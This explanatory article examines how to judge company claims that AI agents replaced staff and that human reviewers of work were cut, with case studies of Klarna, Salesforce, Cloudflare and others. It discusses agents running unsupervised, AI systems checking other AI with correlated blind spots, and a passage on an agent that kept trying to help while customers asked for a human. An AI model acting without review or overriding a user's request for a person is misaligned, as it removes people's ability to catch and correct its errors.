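# Job cuts attributed to AI agents and the removal of human reviewers: how to judge the claims

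## What companies claim, and who checks the work

From 2024 to 2026, many companies announced that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little direction, had taken over work from their staff in customer support, operations and engineering. Some of these companies also cut people whose job was to check work. Outsiders usually have little evidence beyond the company's own account.

Cloudflare, a San Francisco company that sells internet security and network services, gave two accounts of one round of job cuts in May 2026. *Building for the future*, an email to all staff from the two founders, Prince and Zatlyn, announced more than 1,100 job losses. The founders wrote that the company's use of AI had risen by more than 600% in three months and that employees ran thousands of agent sessions a day. Two weeks later, in the newspaper column *How I Choose Which Cloudflare Employees to Replace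 With AI*, the chief executive, Prince (2026), classed most of the people he had just laid off as "measurers". Angelo (2026), in *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce*, reported that this group included middle management, finance, legal and internal auditing.

The 600% figure counts agent activity, so it doesn't show what agents can do alone. A session adds one to the count whether an employee reads every line of the result or nobody reads it. The starting level is also missing, so readers can work out that activity rose to more than seven times the earlier amount, but not how much activity that is. The remark about measurers looks like better evidence because it concerns people who, in some cases at least, checked work before it took effect. Whether it is better depends on what those people checked, and on who or what checks it now.

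### What an agent is, and when it works alone

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, quotes definitions from two companies. OpenAI's emphasizes the result, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's emphasizes the process, describing systems in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". For judging claims about job cuts, the useful distinction is between agents and chatbots. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps without a person directing each one, using tools (other software, such as a web browser or a payment system).

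When a customer asks an online shop for a refund, a chatbot recites the refund policy, while an agent can handle the whole request. It looks up the order, compares the delivery date with the policy, decides whether to refund her, instructs the payment system and writes to her, without anyone prompting each step. A person may still review the refund before the money goes out, but calling the system an "agent" doesn't show whether anyone did.

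*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a scale for this. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it sets five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead and gives advice when asked. The last two roles are approver and observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, says that the agent turns to an approver only in specified risky situations that need approval, and that an observer can only monitor the agent. In the shop, an approver might see every refund above $200, while an observer would see a running total.

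An agent operates unsupervised when its work takes effect without a person checking it first. An agent with an observer always operates this way, and an agent with an approver does so for every refund under the limit, which may be nearly all of them. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" in their scale of autonomy to be another AI system, so an agent that answers to a second agent can rank low on the scale and still operate unsupervised if no person looks at the result.

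Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can run by itself on simple, well-defined tasks. Unsupervised operation is therefore evidence of what a company permits, not of how well its agents do the work.

### Doing work and checking it

Checking means comparing work, such as a refund, an invoice or computer code, with what it should be, so that somebody can correct it. A review role is a job whose main duty is to approve, inspect, test or audit work done by other people or by machines. Most jobs include some checking, but that alone does not make them review roles. For example, an engineer who spends an hour a day reading colleagues' code does not hold a review role. If she leaves, the company mainly loses someone who builds software, along with a little checking.

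Organisations have long had different people do the work and check it. Auditors call this principle segregation of duties, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains as making sure that no one person controls all the critical stages of a process. The principle exists because people are badly placed to notice their own mistakes and don't want to report their own fraud.

AI has changed the relative cost of doing work and checking it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that computing power steadily lowers the cost of doing work, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of checking it can fall. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely made chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which a person can verify in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks cannot be verified that quickly.

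Their model of a single firm makes the trade-off exact. The firm picks a checking budget B that minimises

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L

where C(B) is the cost of the checking, L is the amount of work agents do, and s(B) is the share of that work the firm can verify on the budget. The term τ measures how closely the agents' conduct matches what people intend, and ℓ is the price the firm itself pays when unverified work goes wrong. The best budget rises with L and with ℓ, and falls as τ rises.

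A firm running many more agents should therefore spend more on checking, other things equal. If it employs fewer checkers instead, software may have made checking cheaper, the agents may have become more reliable, or somebody outside the firm may bear the cost of mistakes. The firm may also have cut the posts for reasons unrelated to agents. The model is theoretical and cannot show which explanation is right, but it shows why a smaller checking staff alone is weak evidence of better agents.

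### Five kinds of check

Checks differ in when they happen and in how much of the work a person sees.

*Approval before release* requires someone with authority to approve work before it takes effect. For example, a school office cannot send a letter to parents until the head teacher has signed it, though on a busy day the head may sign without reading it.

*A second reader* checks the whole piece for mistakes, as a copy editor does with a newspaper article. Second readers often lack the power to stop publication, but they tend to read more closely than the person who signs.

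*Testing* means trying something out, and it finds only the faults it triggers. If a mechanic drives a repaired car round the block before the owner collects it, the drive will reveal bad brakes but probably not a heater that fails in January.

A *sampling audit* checks a chosen fraction of finished work. *AS 2315*, from the US auditing standards body PCAOB, defines the practice as applying a procedure to "less than 100 percent of the items" in a group to evaluate some characteristic of the group. Most individual errors will go uncaught. If a call-centre supervisor listens to ten randomly chosen calls out of a thousand, and one call in a hundred goes badly wrong, the supervisor will hear no bad calls about nine times in ten.

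A supermarket self-checkout attendant is *handling cases passed up by a machine* when she comes over because the till has flagged a bottle of wine or an unexpected weight. She uses real judgement, but only on the sales the till flags, so she doesn't see those it wrongly treats as ordinary.

Approval, second reading and testing happen before the work takes effect, while a sampling audit usually happens afterwards. The checkout attendant steps in before a sale is completed, but only if the till has flagged it. The order matters because some errors are hard to undo. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) directs US federal managers to prioritize preventive controls, which stop errors before they happen. According to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that agents' greater autonomy gives people less chance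 to step in before a failure causes harm.

### What can happen to a check

When a company cuts a reviewer's job, the check may continue in another form. For example, if the online shop lets go of the clerk who approved every refund, it may still check refunds in some other way.

The shop may simply stop checking refunds. If an agent issues them, they now go out unsupervised. If people issue them, the change reflects the shop's trust in its staff or its tolerance for losses, and has nothing to do with agents. An announcement can easily leave unclear which of these happened. Prince's category of measurers does not imply that the people in it had been checking agents' output.

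Companies may also automate the checking, and Cloudflare offers two examples. On Cloudflare's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Prince told investors that AI agents now reviewed all of the research and development staff's contributions to production code, the code that runs the live service. He also described a move to AI systems that audit every business risk continuously. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Who did I decide to replace with AI?’*, the company's internal auditors used to examine a handful of risk areas each quarter. Both checks cover more than before. It is unclear from Prince's remark about code whether an engineer also reads the changes before they go live. Internal audit mostly examines what a business has already done, so automating it need not change whether a person checks work beforehand.

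On the call, Prince described the AI reviewer as a "tireless and uncorrelated set of eyes". The usefulness of an automated check depends partly on whether its errors really are uncorrelated with those of other checkers. If two checkers each miss one error in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they miss the same errors. Catalini and colleagues expect correlated blind spots when AI verifies AI, and expect the clean results to create false confidence. An AI reviewer may well catch errors that a human programmer overlooks, but 97% of Cloudflare's research and development staff use AI coding tools, so the reviewing agents are presumably reading a good deal of code that other AI systems helped to write.

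A third possibility is to check only a sample. If a manager reviews one refund in twenty before payment, the other 95% go out unsupervised, and if she reviews them after payment, all of them do. With review after payment, she still learns how often the agent errs and can withdraw it. That gives the shop far more control than having no check, although both arrangements are unsupervised by definition.

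The shop may also have the employee who starts the agent read its decisions before they take effect. The agent is still supervised, but the shop no longer has separate people doing the work and checking it. An employee with four hundred refunds to confirm before lunch will be tempted to approve them without reading them, and refunds approved that way are unsupervised even if the procedure manual requires a review.

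Or the shop may leave the agent unsupervised and rely on customers to catch its mistakes. If the agent pays a buyer the wrong amount, the shop finds out when the buyer complains. Most of the errors it hears about are therefore underpayments, because buyers who receive too much mostly don't write in.

### Two questions and the steps to answer them

The first question about such an announcement is whether the cut was substitution, meaning that a job was removed because an agent now does a task a person once did. Heavy use of AI does not establish this. The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO Prince says builders and sellers are safe* noted that Cloudflare had offered no hard evidence that AI had taken over, or could take over, the work of more than 1,100 people. Angelo reported a suspicion among business leaders that some firms are "AI washing", or crediting AI with cuts they made for other reasons.

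Whether agents have replaced workers is a separate question from whether agents now work without human review, and the answers can differ. A company may replace its auditors with agents while its engineers still read everything the coding agents produce. Another may cut its reviewers purely to save money, which leaves its agents unsupervised even though no agent has taken over anyone's task.

Answering the second question requires a signpost. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* uses the term for an event or threshold showing that an assumption behind a plan has broken or become dangerously weak. In his example, a couple has booked dinner on a restaurant patio, and a morning forecast of evening rain is a signpost that they may not get the good weather they assumed. For AI agents, a signpost is an observable event that should change one's estimate of how far they have moved towards unsupervised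 operation. The assumption here is that a person still checks the agents' work before it takes effect. The removal of reviewers and a jump in agent use are both possible signposts, and each is stronger evidence against that assumption the less often it would happen if the assumption were true.

A reader can take an announcement through these steps:

1. Work out what the company claims, and whether it describes work that agents already do or work it expects them to do.
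2. Trace where the work went, starting with customer support.
3. Test the other possible reasons for the cut.
4. See what layoff counts and labour statistics can add to one company's account.
5. Find out whether the people removed were checkers.
6. Look at what has happened to reviewers and testers in software engineering.
7. Check whether quality held after the reviewers had gone.
8. Compare the removal of reviewers with rising use of agents as evidence of unsupervised operation.

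## Working out what an announcement says

The first step is to find the company's own words, because journalists often change a claim when they shorten it. A company making a large cut usually sends a message to staff and, if its shares are listed, publishes a filing or holds a call with investors. Both are worth reading because, according to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026), investors want proof that spending on AI is paying off, while employees don't want to hear that their leaders are thinking of replacing them.

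Companies make six different claims about AI and jobs, often several in one announcement. Only two of these claims imply that agents are already doing any of the work.

### Six claims

*Agents do work equal to N people.* Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. The unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), the work one full-time employee does. Suppose the online shop's software settles 12,000 refunds a month and a clerk used to settle 1,200. The shop can say that the software does the work of ten people even if it never employed more than four. The figure means little unless the refunds are as hard as the ones the clerks handled and stay settled. Case records would show this if they included the clerks' old rate, the cases the software closed without help, and the share that customers reopened.

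Some announcements claim substitution, meaning that the company cut jobs because AI agents now do the tasks. Marc Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce, made this claim in 2025 when he said AI had helped cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". The claim is true only if agents had taken on the tasks by the time the jobs were cut, and the tasks had not moved to a contractor or stopped. The best record for checking this is a monthly count of tasks, split by who or what did them, alongside the job titles of the people who left.

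*The company cut jobs because it expects agents to do the tasks.* This kind of cut requires only a forecast. The company should be able to produce a dated plan naming the tasks and the systems that will take them over. Outsiders can test the forecast only later, by checking whether the company advertises the same jobs again.

*Jobs were cut to pay for AI.* In the University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (2026), Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, distinguishes cuts that AI makes possible from cuts that fund it. He cites Meta, which was reportedly planning to lay off as much as 20% of its workforce while committing $600 billion to data centres and AI researchers. The claim that cuts fund AI can be true even if no AI agent works, as long as the savings go into AI. Company accounts can show payroll falling as AI spending rises, but this is weaker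 evidence than it looks, because a company that would have built the data centres anyway can say that any saving paid for them.

*AI has damaged the company's market.* Customers may be using AI instead of buying the product, which will reduce sales and renewals. Or investors may only fear that customers will switch to AI, in which case only the share price falls. A Financial Times analysis in The Irish Times found that many of the layoffs came from software companies whose shares had dropped in an AI-driven sell-off in 2026.

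*The company hires fewer people as others leave.* This can happen without anyone losing a job. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times that AI was enabling much of the decline in hiring she saw, since people could do a little more with less. She did not find the big layoff announcements credible. Testing whether AI explains a decline in hiring would require data on workload and on hires and departures by type of job, because a hiring freeze unrelated to AI produces the same headcount.

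### Sorting five announcements

Atlassian, an Australian maker of workplace software, cut about 1,600 jobs, a tenth of its staff, in March 2026. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, told employees that the purpose was to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" (Atlassian, 2026). That is a claim about how the company would pay for AI and sales. He added that the company's approach was not "AI replaces people", but that it would be "disingenuous to pretend" AI did not change how many roles some areas needed. He did not name the areas, so a reader can't tell whether agents had already taken over tasks there or he expected them to.

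AI may also have hurt Atlassian in the market, but any harm it had done by the time of the announcement was to the share price and not to sales. Cannon-Brookes wrote to staff that the bar for a great software company had risen, and The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* reported that the shares had lost more than half their value since January, as investors worried that agents would make products like Atlassian's obsolete. Yet he wrote in the same message that cloud revenue had grown by more than 25% in the latest quarter.

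Autodesk, which makes design software, announced about 1,000 job losses in January 2026. The Financial Times grouped it with Atlassian as a company moving money towards AI. But in Autodesk's *Organizational update to our employees* (2026), the chief executive listed three reasons "in priority order". The first was finishing an overhaul of the sales organisation that had taken several years, and the second was expanding in AI and cloud products. He also denied that the cuts were "an effort to replace people with AI". In a filing with the US securities regulator, quoted in Schnitger Corp's *Autodesk to RIF 7% of staff* (2026), the company promised to reinvest only "a portion" of the savings in "key strategic priorities". Most of this cut is an ordinary reorganisation and fits none of the six claims.

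Reporters and Oracle, the database and cloud company, explained its job cuts differently. The Next Web's *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* treated the cuts as a way to pay for data centres, and the Financial Times attributed them to increased investment in AI. But in its annual report, Oracle (2026) told investors that its use of AI across its operations has "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". This is closest to a claim of substitution, because it attributes past job cuts to AI doing work inside Oracle. Oracle may well be spending the savings on data centres too. However, the statement comes from the section on business risks, where companies list whatever might later go wrong, and it doesn't give the number of jobs cut. Just before it, Oracle gave other reasons for adjusting its workforce, including management changes,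 product changes and performance issues, so nobody outside the company can tell how many jobs were lost because of AI.

Procter & Gamble (P&G), the consumer goods company, plans to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), a Dow Jones report. Luc Reynaert, the head of product supply, described the plan at an investor event on 19 November 2026 and linked it to lower supply-chain costs and more automation. This claim is anticipatory and may have little to do with agents, since automation in a factory or warehouse can mean robots and conveyor belts. Reports of the savings also differ. Dow Jones gave $1.8 billion a year by the end of the decade, only partly from the job cuts, whereas the headline in the Austrian business magazine trend, *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau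 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), credited the cuts with $10 billion by 2030.

The attribution of job cuts to AI at Allstate, a large US insurer, is second-hand. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) took it from a radio interview with Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts announced job cuts. A month earlier, Allstate's chief executive, Thomas Wilson, had spoken about AI in different terms, telling investors that the company had expanded its assistant "to handle millions of service calls", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026). Like Cloudflare's 600% figure, this measures usage, but only loosely, because it could refer to calls already taken or to calls the system can now take. The job cuts are best left unsorted until a reader has Allstate's own wording about them.

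### Forecast or result

Many announcements leave it unclear whether agents already do the work. A *Harvard Business Review* article of January 2026 drew on a survey of 1,006 executives around the world, conducted in December 2025. The results suggest that the safer guess is that agents don't do the work yet. According to Intelligibberish (2026), a blog, 60% had already reduced headcount in anticipation of AI. Cheapism, a consumer site, reported that only 2% of organisations had made large reductions tied to AI they had put to use. Tom's Hardware summarised the results similarly, saying that companies had mostly acted on AI's expected potential and not on evidence of improvement.

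Quoting these two percentages side by side tends to make the gap look bigger than it is. The 2% covers only large cuts, so an organisation that let four people go after a successful trial would not be counted. Intelligibberish also described the figure as a share of the cuts, whereas Cheapism described it as a share of organisations. Cheapism's version is more plausible, because a survey that asks each executive about one organisation produces shares of organisations.

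*AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, reports that 32% of those surveyed in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. In 2026 only 14% reported that it had, and 39% expected a reduction in the year to come. The 14% is hard to reconcile with the 60% from a few months earlier, but the surveys had different questions and respondents, and an executive who trimmed a team with AI in mind may not describe the result as a reduction due to AI. The 60% is therefore a poor estimate of how many companies have lost jobs to AI. In both surveys, though, expectations ran well ahead of results, so an announcement that could describe either a forecast or a result is more likely to describe a forecast.

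### Numbers that are easy to misread

P&G's plan already appears in a count of job cuts. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the cuts that US-based employers announced in November 2026 at 75,321, of which 15,790 were in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters. A year earlier the Ohio figure was 1,380. P&G has 52,000 employees in the affected areas, according to trend, and 30% of 52,000 is 15,600. The Ohio total therefore very probably includes the whole plan at the top of its range. If so, because those employees work in 35 countries, a job cut at a factory abroad in 2029 would be counted as an Ohio job cut in November 2026.

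A plan that runs to 2030 may also involve few dismissals. If 5% of a workforce leaves each year and the company replaces nobody, the workforce shrinks by about 19% in four years, which is close to the low end of P&G's range. In a separate, earlier plan, P&G (2025) expected to cut up to 7,000 non-manufacturing roles over two years. Someone reading only headlines could easily confuse the two numbers or add them together.

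Estimates of job losses can also be wrong because of how contractors are counted. P&G's 20% to 30% includes contractors, while the figure of 52,000 refers to employees. Multiplying the two gives 10,400 to 15,600 posts, but some of those may belong to contractors, and the percentage may apply to a workforce larger than 52,000. A company that ends a contract with an outside call centre can truthfully report no layoffs, even though several hundred people there have lost their work.

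Oracle's headcount fell from about 162,000 to 141,000 in the year to May 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail (2026). The Financial Times described this as 21,000 roles cut, but the figure is a net change. It includes resignations and retirements, and new hires offset some of the departures, so the number dismissed could be higher or lower. Oracle spent $1.84 billion on severance and other exit costs, up from $374 million the year before, so dismissals clearly account for a good part of the fall.

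FTE figures can mislead readers the most, because they look like headcounts. The online shop whose software does the work of ten people may have dismissed four clerks, or none if it moved them to other jobs. The other six may be people it would otherwise have hired as it grew.

### The denials of summer 2026

By August 2026 executives had become more careful. Axios contrasted the earlier boasts from Klarna and Salesforce with three recent statements. Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, told staff in July that the 4,800 roles the company was eliminating were "not being replaced by AI". Patreon, which lets fans pay artists and writers directly, cut 20% of its staff. Its chief executive, Jack Conte, wrote in an email quoted by 404 Media that this was not "because we believe AI replaces humans". In August the online marketplace Etsy cut 220 jobs, and its chief executive, Kruti Patel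 Goyal, said the decisions "weren't driven by AI". HCAMag's *Not AI-driven* reports that she also denied having had a cost-cutting target.

The change is less abrupt than those examples suggest, since Autodesk had issued its denial in January and Atlassian a qualified one in March. The denials also differ in how much they rule out. Coleman's rules out only substitution. Coleman went on to write in *The latest in our company transformation* that AI could now automate some of the tasks employees do every day, and that Microsoft was aligning its investment and people with its priorities. Both remarks are consistent with anticipatory cuts and with cuts that pay for AI. Goyal's denial is broader and, taken literally, rules out all six claims. Even so, Retail Dive quoted her as saying that AI "is changing how all of us work", and an Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company had wanted to acknowledge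 both points.

Executives have reasons to deny replacing workers with AI, just as they had reasons to boast of it. In a poll that Axios cited, 61% of US adults thought AI would mean fewer economic opportunities for most people. Andy Challenger warned that a reputation for replacing employees with software can "taint a company". A denial is therefore weak evidence that agents have not taken over work. Cannon-Brookes's admission that AI reduces the number of roles Atlassian needs in some areas deserves somewhat more weight, because it was awkward to make in a letter to the people losing their jobs. Neither a denial nor an admission is a substitute for records of who did the work before and after the cut.

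| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do work equal to N people | Cases closed without help, cases reopened, and the old rate per employee | A count of conversations or sessions |
| Posts went because agents now do the tasks | Task counts by who did them, before and after, and the job titles removed | A fall in headcount |
| Posts went because the company expects agents to do the tasks | A dated plan for named tasks, then later hiring records | A general statement that AI is changing work |
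| Posts went to pay for AI | Savings and AI budgets that move together, ideally in a plan made before the cut | High spending on AI |
| AI has damaged the market | Lost sales or renewals, and customers' reasons for leaving | A fall in the share price |
| Fewer hires as people leave | Hires, departures and workload for each type of job | Fewer job adverts |

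## Tracing where the work went: customer support

A company that cuts support staff still has customers with questions. The second step is to find out who or what answers them now. It works like bookkeeping, because the requests that came in before the cut have to turn up somewhere afterwards. For any month,

W = A + P + C + U

where W is the number of requests under the old arrangement, A is the number that agents finish, P is the number that people finish, C is the number that customers sort out for themselves, and U is the number that nobody deals with. P includes the remaining staff, contractors and offshore teams. Companies usually announce a figure for A, or something that looks like A, and say little about the rest.

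Suppose the online shop used to get 10,000 requests a month, and its own clerks answered them all. It installs an agent, lets half the clerks go and reports that AI handles 70% of requests. The agent did open 7,000 conversations, but it solved the problem in only 4,000. It passed 1,200 to a person, and the customer gave up in the other 1,800. Of those customers, 500 found the answer on the shop's help pages and 1,300 never got one. People dealt with the 1,200 requests the agent passed on and the 3,000 that never reached it, or 4,200 in all, and a contractor abroad took 1,500 of those. These outcomes account for all 10,000 requests (4,000 + 4,200 + 500 + 1,300), of which the agent solved 40%.

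Even 40% may overstate the agent's share of the work, because some requests take longer than others. If clerks would have spent three minutes on each of the agent's 4,000 cases and spend twenty minutes on each of the 4,200 left to them, the agent has replaced 200 hours of work and 1,400 hours remain. The agent's share is then one eighth.

W also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a company may get more questions because it has more customers, or fewer because it has made its invoices clearer. A customer who gives up on the AI agent and telephones the next day may also appear in the records as two requests.

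### What "handled by AI" counts

A conversation that a company describes as "handled by AI" may have ended with an answer, a transfer to a person, or the customer leaving. Only the first belongs in A. Even "resolved" does not always mean that the customer got an answer.

Salesforce uses its own agent product, Agentforce, on its customer help site. It counts a session there as resolved if it ended without a hand-off to a person, and as abandoned only if the customer left before asking anything. Read literally, these definitions mean that a session is resolved even if the customer asks a question, gets a useless answer and closes the window. Salesforce separately counts the cases in which the customer confirms that the agent solved the problem. That number is closer to A, although many satisfied customers will leave without confirming anything.

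Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* sets a stricter test for its own support agent. The agent must give a complete answer, and a language model must then classify the conversation as resolved. This excludes useless answers if the model detects them. Zendesk, which sells support software and so has an interest in the comparison, warns that some platforms count abandoned chats as resolutions.

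Salesforce's own figures show how much a resolution rate can depend on its definition. CX Today's *Salesforce Champions Unheralded Product Growth, Closes 5,000 Agentforce Deals* reported that Agentforce had resolved 84% of 380,000 requests and that only 2% had needed a person. The other 14%, about 53,000 requests, were in neither group. Tableau, a Salesforce company, gave the resolution rate as "more than 85%" and as "nearly 80%" in the same paragraph. Salesforce later put it at 63%. The agent may have been taking harder questions by then, or the company may have changed how it counted, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent got worse. Comparing these rates, or multiplying them by a number of conversations, is unreliable without knowing what each one includes.

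A low rate of transfers from AI agents to people can be a sign of poor service. Bernard Slowey, who led the project at Salesforce, told VentureBeat that his team had celebrated when only 1% of conversations went to a person. Then they read the conversations and found frustrated customers asking for a human while the AI agent kept trying to help. Salesforce made it easier to reach a person, and the rate rose to about 5%. The share of work done by AI would have been higher before this fix, even though the service was worse.

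### Klarna

Klarna's February 2024 announcement is probably the best-known claim of this kind. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats in its first* reproduces the text. Klarna's AI assistant, built with OpenAI's technology, had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said that the assistant was doing work equivalent to that of 700 full-time human agents, that repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%, and that customers now finished in under two minutes, down from eleven.

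If 2.3 million was two thirds of the chats, the total was about 3.45 million, and about 1.15 million went elsewhere. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work of*, Klarna's chief executive said that many customers in those remaining chats typed "Agent" as their first message because they had learned from other companies' chatbots to expect nothing useful. He also said that the AI still did not resolve many complex queries well.

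Before Klarna introduced the assistant, its support agents worked for outside companies. "They're outsourced", Siemiatkowski told CBS News, in an interview quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna explains*. Klarna told Gizmodo that four or five large international partners supported its customer service and that it had made no cuts as a result of the assistant. In the Sequoia interview, Siemiatkowski said these firms employ hundreds of thousands of people and have many other clients, so nobody had lost a job "as far as I know". But the written summary published with that interview attributes the saving to "replacing 700 full-time contractors".

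Both versions may be accurate. Klarna could have cut the hours it buys by the equivalent of 700 people while the contractors moved those people to other clients. Klarna's headcount never included these workers, so only the contractors' records would show whether they were moved.

**Whether 700 is plausible.** Dividing 2.3 million conversations by 700 gives about 3,300 a month for each agent, or 150 in a working day. That is one every three minutes or so in an eight-hour day, though a chat with a person took eleven minutes. The eleven minutes include waiting because, as Siemiatkowski explained, human agents often had several chats open at once and customers waited while the agent was busy with another. A person would need to keep between three and four chats open all day, without a break, to get through 150.

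Few agents could keep up the pace needed for 700 of them to handle all 2.3 million conversations a month, so Klarna probably did not treat every conversation as one that an agent would have had to work through. If a person completes 60 chats each working day, 700 people complete about 920,000 a month, which is 40% of the assistant's total. The other 60% would then be conversations that the customer dropped, that went on to a person, or that were too minor to count. The rate of 60 chats a day is a guess, and a reader who knows Klarna's real rate could replace it. Still, the arithmetic suggests that 700 is not wildly inflated. If Klarna had wanted the largest possible number, it could have divided all 2.3 million conversations by the same rate and announced more than 1,700.

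Another check is to compare the 700 with the whole support workforce. Sumability's *Klarna's AI Assistant Handles 2.3M Customer Chats, Cutting Work of 700 Employees*, a machine-written digest and so a weak source, says Klarna expected its customer service staff to fall from 3,000 to 2,300. If that is right, the assistant took over two thirds of the chats but less than a quarter of the labour. The rest of the labour would have gone into telephone calls, emails and the harder chats. The harder work includes disputes in which a shopper says a parcel never came and the shop says it did. Klarna had first used AI on these disputes to help its human staff, and Siemiatkowski recalled that within about two months the staff had cleared a permanent backlog and were asking for more cases. That gain belongs in P, since people were still finishing the cases.

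**The 2022 layoffs.** Klarna's 2022 layoffs came before its AI assistant, although many retellings say the company fired 700 people and gave their jobs to a chatbot. In May 2022 Klarna cut about 700 of its 7,000 employees, and the trade publication Payments Dive reported that Siemiatkowski blamed inflation and shifting consumer sentiment. The confusion comes from the number 700 appearing again in the 2024 announcement, a match Fast Company pointed out. Klarna told Gizmodo that the assistant was "in no way connected" to the earlier cuts. The dates support Klarna's account, since Siemiatkowski first tried ChatGPT in November 2022, six months after the layoffs, and the assistant went live more than a year after that. The 2022 cuts also fell on Klarna's own employees, while the 2024 figure measures contractors' work.

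Klarna later shrank from about 5,000 employees to almost 3,000, according to Siemiatkowski, who said that AI was not the only reason, PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO* reports. In 2024 he had told the Financial Times that Klarna spoke internally of about 2,000 employees, as Fortune (2024) reported. These figures count Klarna's own employees, so the fall cannot be added to the 700 or used to confirm it.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight in organising its customer service and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a plan in which AI answers the easy questions, humans provide a "VIP" service, and agents recruited from among Klarna's own customers log in when demand is high. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support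 Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) mentions reports that Klarna had also assigned marketing, engineering and legal staff to answer the telephone. If so, some support work had moved to people whose job titles would exclude them from a count of support staff.

Klarna kept the assistant running, however, and had no dismissed support employees to rehire. In an account of its own workforce, Salesforce writes that Klarna made headlines in 2023 for replacing 700 customer service employees and hired humans again within a year. Salesforce gets the year wrong and counts contractors' hours as employees. It also omits that Klarna later claimed the assistant was doing more work.

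On an earnings call in November 2025, Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). GPA dates the earlier figure of 700 to the beginning of 2025, but Klarna had been using it since February 2024, so the 22% rise took 21 months.

Customer growth could account for much of the rise in the FTE figure. Siemiatkowski put Klarna's customers at about 100 million in 2024, and Klarna (2026) reported more than 120 million in its results for the second quarter of 2026. Even if the assistant's share of chats had stayed the same, it would have handled more of them because more people were asking. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the assistant had learned to handle harder cases.

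The $60 million saving works out to about $70,000 for each of the 853 agents. In 2024 Siemiatkowski had put the gain at about $40 million a year, or $57,000 for each of 700 agents. These amounts should correspond to what Klarna paid its contractors, including supervision, premises and profit, so the agents would have earned much less. A cost of $70,000 per agent is possible for support in Swedish or German but looks high as an average across a global workforce. The $60 million may also be a running total since launch. Over 21 months, that would be about $34 million a year, or $40,000 per agent, and the annual saving would not have grown since 2024.

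The headline figures omit the period the $60 million covers and whether Klarna subtracted the cost of running the AI, both of which are needed to choose between these readings. They also omit how the company converts conversations into a number of agents and how many hours it still buys from its partners, which would help.

By late 2026 the public estimate had hardly moved. Sacra reports that early in the year Klarna was still citing more than 850 agents. But the meaning of "AI assistant" has changed. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), a release of 17 November, uses the term for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that finds and buys products. If Klarna publishes a new count of assistant conversations, readers will need to check how many were support requests and how many were shopping requests.

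### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer telephone calls. Those 45 jobs, in direct banking, were part of a total of 90, according to Campbell (2025) in *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts*. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

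Even on the bank's figure, 2,000 calls a week do not easily account for 45 posts. Each person would take about 44 calls a week, or nine a day, which would allow 50 minutes per call in a full-time week of 37.5 hours. If a call and its paperwork took ten minutes, 2,000 calls would fill the time of about nine people. The other 36 posts would need a different explanation, such as duties away from the telephone or a fall in calls for some other reason.

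Finance Sector Union's *WIN* reports members' accounts that call volumes were rising rather than falling, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer calls. In terms of the balance, work supposedly in A was turning up in P, done by staff on overtime or by team leaders who had other work to do. The bot may still have taken 2,000 calls a week while the total rose by more than that. Whether the 45 posts were still needed depended on how many calls were left for people.

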